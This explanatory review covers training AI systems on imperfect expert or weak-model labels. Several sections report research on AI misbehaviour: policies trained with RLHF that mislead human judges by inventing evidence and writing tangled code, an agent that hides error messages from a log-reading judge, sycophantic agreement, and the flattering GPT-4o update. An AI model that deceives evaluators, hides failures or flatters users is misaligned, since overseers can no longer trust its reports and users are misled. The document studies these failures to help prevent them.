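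Weak-to-strong training tests which of these happens by replacing the expert with a smaller model, the teacher. Researchers train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. They also have the correct answers, so they can measure whether the student outperforms its teacher. The setup is meant to represent people supervising systems that may surpass them.

### The founding experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Each comparison took three training runs. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They trained a large model on the small model's labels. Then they trained the same large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They call this last result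 the ceiling, and they report the student's success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

A higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate student. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, label photographs for two newer models. One student reached 60.7% and the other 64.2%. The less accurate student had the higher PGR (58% against 42%) because its ceiling was only 63.7%, while the other's was 74.9%.

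With ordinary training on the teacher's labels, the main results differed a good deal by task:

| Task | What the model had to do | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answer yes-or-no questions on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best next move | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were closer in size |
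| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students beat their teachers in almost every case, which is surprising for models trained only to reproduce their teachers' labels. But the results were poorest for reward modelling, the task developers use to train chatbots on human judgement. The "correct" labels for that task were people's choices, so a student that did as well as a model trained on them would still share any mistakes those people made.

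In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap, and some did worse than the same model without any training on puzzles. Passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size helped in chess, but gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. In reward modelling, training the student first on the text of all the answers, ignoring which ones people had preferred, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. However, some of those answers came from people or stronger models and may have given the student a hint.

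### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

Burns and colleagues also changed the training objective so that the student could keep its own answer when it was confident. Their confidence loss trains the student towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the student's 0.8 rounds up to 1 and the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its disagreement. The weight α starts at 0, so at first the student learns only from the teacher's labels. It rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

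For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made small students slightly worse, and on some datasets it didn't help. These mixed results are roughly what one would expect, since the method reinforces both the right and wrong answers the student already leans towards.

The rounding threshold also has to suit the data. Burns and colleagues set it so that half the examples in each batch counted as true, which worked for their datasets because about half the statements were true. For a rare disease, a developer would have to estimate the proportion of sick patients, perhaps from the teacher's labels. Labels from an expert who misses a quarter of the cases would make that estimate too low.

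### Why a student can beat its teacher

Random errors mostly cancel when a model learns from many examples. A small model's errors are not random, but they may have nearly the same effect as random errors if the larger model learning from them cannot easily predict them. Burns and colleagues found signs of this. Students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, but larger students copied fewer, even though they had more capacity to copy.

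A simpler experiment isolated the cause. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one language model's internal representation of a set of science questions. The teacher classifiers could use only some of the representation's features, while the students could use all of them, so a student could reproduce its teacher exactly. These students hardly improved on their teachers. When Burns and colleagues instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the teachers' labels, the students became much more accurate than the labels they had learned from. The two sets of labels differed only in whether their errors had a pattern that the student could represent.

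*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses how a student can learn something its teacher cannot. Each example in its artificial data contains easy signals of the correct label, hard signals, or both. The teacher, a linear network, can use the easy signals but does no better than chance on examples that have only hard ones. The student is a two-layer network that can use both kinds.

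In the retinal example, suppose some diseased eyes show large haemorrhages, some show microaneurysms, and many show both. The teacher recognises only the haemorrhages. On photographs with both signs, it gives the right label, and from these the student can learn that microaneurysms also indicate disease. On photographs with microaneurysms alone, the teacher guesses, and its right and wrong guesses largely cancel out. The student can then diagnose those eyes correctly. This depends on having enough photographs with both signs, and on the teacher's guesses having no pattern. A teacher that called every eye with only microaneurysms healthy would give the student a consistent but wrong rule to learn.

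The advantage can also disappear with further training. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, a student trained on plenty of data made almost no errors on new examples while it still disagreed with many of its teacher's labels. When they kept training it until it matched every label, its error rate rose back to about the teacher's. Burns and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then fall when the student was much larger than the teacher, often during the first pass through the data. In those cases the student was learning the general pattern of the teacher's mistakes. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it was not memorising individual wrong labels, which is the problem early stopping usually guards against.

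*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training for too long on weak labels, a conclusion it draws from theoretical bounds on the student's error. It is hard to know when to stop. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked improved the PGR by 15 points over training to the end. Stopping when the student agreed most with held-out labels from the teacher, which requires no correct answers, achieved only about a third of that improvement.

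### Which mistakes pass through

Burns and colleagues planted errors in the labels in several ways, always keeping the number of wrong labels the same. In one version, they mislabeled the longest questions. Length is easy for a language model to detect, and the student learned this error much faster than it learned a small model's natural mistakes.

The most extreme version added the teacher's verdict to the text of every question, in the form "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", so the strong model could copy the teacher just by reading that sentence. With ordinary training, the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 80% to 5%.

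Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, derive a general rule for how a linear student model that learns from one example at a time inherits its teacher's errors. The student first fits the combinations of features that vary most in the data. It inherits the teacher's errors one for one in the combinations it has learned, while errors in those it has barely learned hardly affect it. With longer training, the student learns more of the task but also inherits more of the errors, so the best time to stop balances the two.

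The proof that the student beats its teacher also assumes that both models can represent the whole task and that the task depends on only a few combinations of features. The teacher's errors then come only from its limited training data. Wu and colleagues show that if the teacher lacks a feature that matters, a student that could use it will still learn not to, however many labels it gets. A specialist who consistently overlooks something relevant is closer to this case than to the one where the student is guaranteed to improve on the teacher.

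Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what this means for choosing a teacher. For a simple linear student, the average squared error is the sum of two parts: the teacher's errors that the student can represent, and the student's own unavoidable error, from aspects of the truth that it cannot represent. The rest of the teacher's error drops out. Li and Cai give an example in which two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, and yet lead to students with errors of 3 and 6. The following split produces those totals:

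| Teacher's error | Part the student copies | Part it filters out | Student's own error | Student's total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

In the second row, the student is worse than its teacher. A developer who compared the teachers' accuracy would see no difference between the two rows.

So the most accurate expert is not always the best teacher. A hospital might get a better program by training it on the labels of a doctor who makes scattered mistakes than on those of a doctor who makes fewer mistakes but always misreads the same kind of photograph. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and only 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai also prove that it is impossible to tell which teacher is better from any amount of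 unlabelled data without some correct labels or extra assumptions. Their results cover linear students with squared error, and all their experiments are synthetic, so nobody yet knows how often the more accurate of two real experts would be the worse teacher.

The number of labels also matters. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a student with exactly the same abilities as its teacher, trained until it fits every label. The student can still beat the teacher, but only if the number of labels is within certain limits, because it learns too little of the task from too few labels and can reconstruct the teacher's errors from too many. In a second model, where the student is larger than the teacher, the student's size is sometimes the limiting factor, and more labels then help. They cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues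 in which language models also lost their advantage over the teacher after training on enough of its labels.

This goes against the usual expectation that more data is better. A few thousand expert labels may be too few to reach the harmful range, but a developer could reach it by training a model on those labels and then using that model to grade millions of new examples, as happens with a reward model.

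### Teachers that rely on a misleading cue

Many expert labels and datasets contain a cue that usually goes with the right answer but is irrelevant to it, such as the bluish tint a camera gives photographs from a hospital with severe cases. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the teacher has learned such a cue.

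Liu and colleagues used four sets of images, each with a pattern that most of the images followed, such as a background that matched the kind of bird or animal in the foreground. Images that broke the pattern made up 0% to 5% of the original training sets. The researchers varied this minority's share both in the labelled images used to train the teacher and in the unlabelled images that the teacher then labelled for the student. They paired up five pretrained image models and trained only the final classification layer of each.

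Their theory, for a simplified regression problem, splits each model's error into ordinary noise and a part caused by the cue. If the teacher and student represent the cue in unrelated ways, the cue's part has a simple form. For a test set with equal groups, the teacher's part is proportional to the squared difference between 50% and the minority's share in its own training data. The student's is proportional to the squared difference between the shares in the pool and in the teacher's data. Leaving out the common factor, which is larger when the groups look more different to the teacher, gives:

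| Minority share in teacher's data | Minority share in the pool | Teacher's error from the cue | Student's error from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 5% | 0 | 0.20 |

The student always outperforms the teacher, given enough labels, when a group's share of the teacher's training data matches its share of the pool the teacher labels. When the shares differ, the student can end up worse than the teacher, however many labels it has. With shares of 40% and 10%, for instance, this happens whenever the groups look different enough. The student does worse because the teacher's labels are most reliable, on average, for the mix of cases it trained on, so a student trained on a pool with a different mix learns more of the teacher's errors.

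Results on real images followed the same pattern. Students of a balanced teacher gained more as the pool became more balanced, but students of a biased teacher gained on average when the pool was equally biased and gained less as Liu and colleagues made it more balanced. A developer who collects a balanced pool to be fair to the minority may therefore lose part of the benefit if the labels come from a teacher that saw few minority cases.

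To reduce the damage, Liu and colleagues retrained each student on the images about which it was most confident, still using the teacher's labels. They also replaced the usual loss with one that penalises strong disagreement less:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label, and q is a number between 0 and 1. When p is 1%, the usual loss, −log p, is 4.6, while this loss is 1.4 with q = 0.7. A wrong label to which the student gives a low probability therefore has less influence. Nobody has to mark which images belong to the minority.

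Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of the 70 combinations of models, datasets and settings. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the mean relative improvement was 21.1% on the bird images and 3.8% and 7.7% on two other datasets. The fourth dataset has no clearly defined worst group.

However, with a biased teacher and a balanced pool, the minority made up a smaller share of the confident images. Part of the improvement in that setting probably comes from leaving out cases the teacher labels badly, so the student still learns little about them directly. The tests also covered only settings where the two shares were far apart, which is where the method had the most to correct.

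### How far small models resemble experts

Burns and colleagues raise two main objections to their own experiment. One is that people make different mistakes from small language models. A student finds it hard to predict a small model's errors, but future models trained on huge amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. If so, the experiment makes the problem look easier than it is. They tried to examine this in their test with the verdict written into each question. When copying was easy, the student recovered almost none of the gap, which supports the objection, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

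The other objection is that the student may have seen the answers in pretraining. Its training text contained a lot of human work on similar questions, so weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that people had already written down. A system that surpassed every expert could not have learned its extra knowledge this way. Burns and colleagues reply with the AlexNet experiment. Its two student models had trained on images without labels, so they had never seen the categories named, yet they recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. This is good evidence that pretraining on the answers is not necessary, at least for classifying images, but it doesn't show how much such pretraining contributed to the language results.

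The objection about the kind of mistake seems more serious for systems trained on expert judgement. Some of the retina specialists described earlier counted fatty deposits out to two disc diameters from the macula, when the correct limit was one. Their mistake follows a simple visual rule, which a network can learn if it can measure the distance. Weak-to-strong training gives no reason to expect such a network to do better than its teachers on those photographs. Burns and colleagues suggest using schoolchildren to supervise strong models, which would at least provide human errors.

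They also measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy against it. They leave for later work whether a student reward model would remain reliable under that kind of optimisation.

### Wrong advice that affects other subjects

In all these experiments, bad labels harmed performance on the task they were for. Training on wrong answers can also change how a language model behaves on other tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with undisclosed security flaws, sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

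Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result to expert-style advice in *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, also from 2025. They fine-tuned models on incorrect answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, some of them only subtly wrong, and the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When they mixed wrong answers with correct ones, the share of wrong answers needed to produce the effect ranged from about 25% to 75%, depending on the field. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect. Edward Turner and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice caused the same kind of spread in much smaller open models.

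Most careful expert datasets probably contain fewer errors than that. The wrong answers in these experiments were also deliberately and consistently bad, whereas an honest specialist's mistakes are mixed with sound advice. The greater risk is a narrow dataset in which one misconception affects a large share of the answers. A developer who tested the model only on that subject would miss the effect on other subjects.

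## Experiments with people as the judges

In the experiments so far, a program or another model stood in for the expert. Real people are harder to fool with a trigger word, but they run out of time, miss evidence and like being agreed with. To test whether a language model learns to exploit these weaknesses, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the human judges do not.

### More approval without more correct answers

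Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The answer key came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a solution to an algorithmic problem. The solution counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

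For the reading task, 35 judges (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

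Wen and colleagues used three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of answer and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The third was for programs, where there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. To imitate their judges, who wrote two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with a judge's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two judges' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

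| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise comes from more convincing wrong answers. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance, partly because an "unsure" verdict counted as a rejection even when the answer was right.

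The judges' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both answers at once. Afterwards, it invented evidence that supported its chosen answer, and its arguments were consistent. Its wrong programs became more tangled, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they were not trying less hard.

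In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct. Its answers improved, and the judges' false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this experiment and found serious flaws in its code. During training, the policy received only the first few hundred tokens (word fragments) of each story, out of about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. A policy trained this way has little to learn except how to sound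 persuasive, because it cannot find the right answer and the reward models cannot recognise it. When they repeated the original experiment, the policy learned to give the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they restored the shortened stories and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but it probably doesn't fully explain the original result.

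The rerun covered one of the three settings and had no human judges. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions. This may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read, but they did not test how much difference it made.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input, because judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other information, and that the original paper never mentions the choice. Their criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training produces the effect, since a developer would normally give the reward model the material it needs. But it does not undermine the human measurements, which showed that people with the passage in front of them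 accepted many more wrong answers from a policy trained on a reward with no access to the facts. Doctors who rate medical answers without looking up the references provide a similar reward.

### Judges who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when judges see only some of what a system did. Their model judge looks at the visible record, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. Training then favours whatever has the highest apparent value. For any policy,

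apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If training produces a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worth less, the last two terms must account for the difference. The judge must either overestimate its work more than the best policy's or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the policy makes its results look better than they are. In the second, overjustification, the policy gives up real value to show the judge that its work is good. They prove that at least one must occur whenever the record depends only on what happened and the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best.

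In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then decides whether to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The judge reads only the log. Stopping after the driver is worth 1 point, a successful installation of CUDA brings the total to 11, and a failed one brings it to −4. The agent can also hide error messages, which lowers the total for a failure to −5. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, so a judge who assigns probability h to a hidden failure values that log at 1 − 6h.

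| Agent's choice after the driver | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, judge 20% suspicious | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, judge 90% suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 5.4 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting judge, the agent learns to hide errors. Suspicion above five in six would remove that incentive. But when the installation will probably fail, the best choice is to stop, and the suspicious judge takes the resulting short log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation and display the likely error, which loses 3.5 points. In a second example, an agent fills the log with detail that the judge does not want, to prove that it did the work.

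A developer who knew exactly what the judge believed could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases and got the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the judge's choices fitted more than one set of values, so the developer could not tell what the judge wanted even with perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs. Nobody knows a real expert's beliefs that precisely. Showing the judge more of the record is a more direct remedy. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor model to read everything an agent had done and report deception, which reduced deception in simulated tasks.

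### A preference for agreement

Some judges have all the evidence and still prefer an answer that agrees with them. A model that learns to seek approval by agreeing is called sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which users' wrong opinions, stated as simply as "I believe the answer is X", led models from seven families to agree 63.7% of the time on average.

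Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in the human comparisons of answers Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Using these features, they correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices in new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

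Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answers people preferred, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, to pick the best of several answers. Its picks were less truthful than those it made when given a prompt asking for the truth. Stronger optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

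Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. They used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries and is meant to capture diverse values. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's grades matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

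| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less) for valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

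Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak overall and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the idea that annotators generally reward flattery, but even a weak preference can matter once a policy trains on it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both the Anthropic and the Chatbot Arena data, equivalent to a lead of about 0.36 points in a reward model's score. Agreeing is also easy for a policy, and may be easier than finding the right answer to a hard question. More worryingly, Chatbot Arena voters preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, which rewards agreement where the user most needs correcting. Even a set of mostly valid claims could teach a reward model to favour agreement in general.

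Replacing people with an automated judge may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a language-model judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judge's instructions played those values down. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to favour sycophantic answers. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised this rate and sometimes lowered it.

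### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had started to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

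The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward takes away 1 point for flattery and user ratings add 2. With weights of 80% on the main reward and 20% on the ratings, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the total by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Training then favors flattery, although neither signal has changed.

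OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were good. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because users who enjoy flattery will approve of a model that flatters them. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good.

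This is OpenAI's early account of its own product, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of each change. It reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, with no further training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has taught deployed systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from training on the judgements of paid annotators, who usually have less of a personal stake in the answer.

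### Critiques and debate

Developers can also try to help the judge. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws. In 2024, Nat McAleese and other OpenAI researchers trained a critic for computer code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone and found about as many bugs.

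Finding more flaws does not always make the verdicts more accurate. Suppose 30 of 100 programs are wrong, and an unaided reviewer catches 15 of them and accepts all the correct ones. With a critic's help, the reviewer catches 22 but also rejects 10 correct programs because of imaginary bugs. The number of wrong verdicts rises from 15 to 18. Whether the critic is worth using depends on how much worse it is to accept a bad program than to reject a good one.

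In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, in the hope that false claims are easier to refute than to defend. Julian Michael and colleagues tested this in 2023 with human debaters and judges who could not read the story being debated. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one, while weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

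Both experiments used the same collection of stories as Wen and colleagues, whose judges got worse when a single model became more persuasive. The debate judges may have done better because each model had an opponent, because they could see which quotations really came from the story, or both. Wen and colleagues' model won approval partly by inventing evidence, so a developer might get some of the benefit of debate just by checking quotations automatically.

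Debate does not always help people judge correctly. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments and counterarguments for both answers to hard reading questions. These people did no better than those who answered without the arguments. But in 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues reported that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two models than after advice from one.

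Wen and colleagues point out that most tests of AI help for human evaluators have not used subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues did. A critic that finds ordinary bugs may miss those in a program written by a model that has been trained for thousands of rounds against the same kind of reviewer.

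## Audits of how often expert references are wrong

In the experiments so far, researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the errors or chosen questions with settled answers. Developers who rely on real experts rarely know the right answers. To learn how often a reference standard is wrong, they have to get someone to check it more carefully than the original experts did. The error rate they find depends on who checks and which cases they check.

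### Three retina specialists before and after discussion

Krause and colleagues ran such a check on retinal photographs. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately, then adjudicated the ones on which they had disagreed. Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussions graded the same photographs. Krause and colleagues scored everyone's original grades against the adjudicated ones, with these results for moderate or worse retinopathy:

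| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, each alone | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Retina specialists, majority vote | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Ophthalmologists, each alone | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Ophthalmologists, majority vote | 83.8% | 98.1% |

Specialists working alone each missed 18% to 26% of the photographs with moderate or worse disease. Majority voting missed 12%, or 25 of 210, and in 22 of those 25 the majority had seen no retinopathy. Across all the photographs, discussion changed the majority grade 113 times, raising it 97 times and lowering it 16 times. A network trained on the majority votes would therefore tend to understate the disease.

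The ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 photographs, about 11% of the total. A retina specialist went through them and noted the likely cause of each difference:

| Cause | Photographs | Ophthalmologists graded too low | Ophthalmologists graded too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Confusion over dust or another artefact | 39 | 6 | 33 |
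| Confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Whether there was a haemorrhage | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The two most common causes led to systematic errors, each mostly pushing the grade in one direction.

The adjudicated grades are still expert opinion, and the three specialists wrote the key they were scored against. They discussed a photograph only when they disagreed about it, so if all three overlooked the same sign, the mistake went into the key. If the specialists had missed cases independently, a majority vote would have missed about 13%, close to the 12% observed. This comparison shows no sign of shared blind spots, but it couldn't detect one common to all three.

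### How the answer key affected a design decision

Krause and colleagues also tested whether their network did better with higher-resolution images. The network of Gulshan and colleagues used photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, in which a microaneurysm might fill one pixel or less. At 779 by 779 pixels, it would fill about seven.

The measure of performance was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher output for a randomly chosen diseased photograph than for a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the adjudicated grades were the answer key, but seemed to add only about 1% when the specialists' majority vote was the key.

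The likely reason is that the majority vote had missed much of the mild disease, classing 80 of the 335 photographs with mild or worse retinopathy as healthy. When a sharper image lets the network detect a microaneurysm in one of these 80, the network's output rises, which counts as a mistake against the majority vote. A developer with only the majority vote might have decided that higher resolution wasn't worth the extra computation. The adjudicated key also gave narrower confidence intervals, which made it easier to tell whether a change had helped.

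The effect did not extend to more serious disease, and the adjudicated grades were most useful where the graders had missed the most. For moderate or worse retinopathy, resolution alone added 0.026 when scored against the majority vote and 0.018 against the adjudicated grades.

Adjudicating a whole training set would be very expensive. Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 photographs, about 0.22% of the number they trained on, and used them to choose the network's settings. The final network had an AUC of 0.986 for moderate or worse disease, up from 0.942 for the original. They credit the adjudicated grades with part of this gain, but they also changed the training data, the resolution and the network's design, so how much the grades contributed is unknown.

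### Intensive-care consultants and their models

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied a less clear-cut judgement than that of the retina specialists, who could reach agreement by looking again at the same photograph. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital used six numbers, including heart rate, blood pressure and doses of two drugs, to label the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels.

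Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.38 on the Glasgow cases. The researchers then ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care database. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.26 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Two hospitals that trained their models on different consultants' labels could therefore get quite different advice.

Some of this seems to come from experts applying different rules, not from carelessness. Models reproduced the labels of two consultants, C2 and C8, particularly well, which suggests that each had applied a consistent rule. But C2 put 3% of the cases in the middle category and 10% in the most severe, while C8 put 37% in the middle and 2% in the most severe. Their models differed in the same way, and kappa between the two models was only 0.27.

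The records also showed that half the patients had left intensive care alive within the hour and the other half had died in that time. Sylolypavan and colleagues counted a model as correct if it gave an A to a patient who left alive or an E to one who died. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One trained on the majority vote of only the most consistent consultants scored 0.44, better than almost every individual consultant's model.

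These scores do not show that the consultants were wrong, because the consultants had judged how ill each patient was, and a patient can be stable without being about to leave. They had also used the label E so rarely that the models had few examples to learn from. The selective vote of consistent consultants was only slightly ahead when the researchers used five hours of readings per patient and a looser definition of a correct answer. In that test, the consultants whose labels were easiest to reproduce tended to have the worse models, which is possible because an expert can apply the wrong rule consistently.

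### Labels made without the evidence experts normally use

Experts may also label less accurately than they judge in practice, because developers often give them less information. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital while it evaluated five AI tools. The tools outlined brain tumours, estimated children's bone age, sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and looked for breast cancer on mammograms and ultrasound. Most of the evaluators were practising radiologists with management duties.

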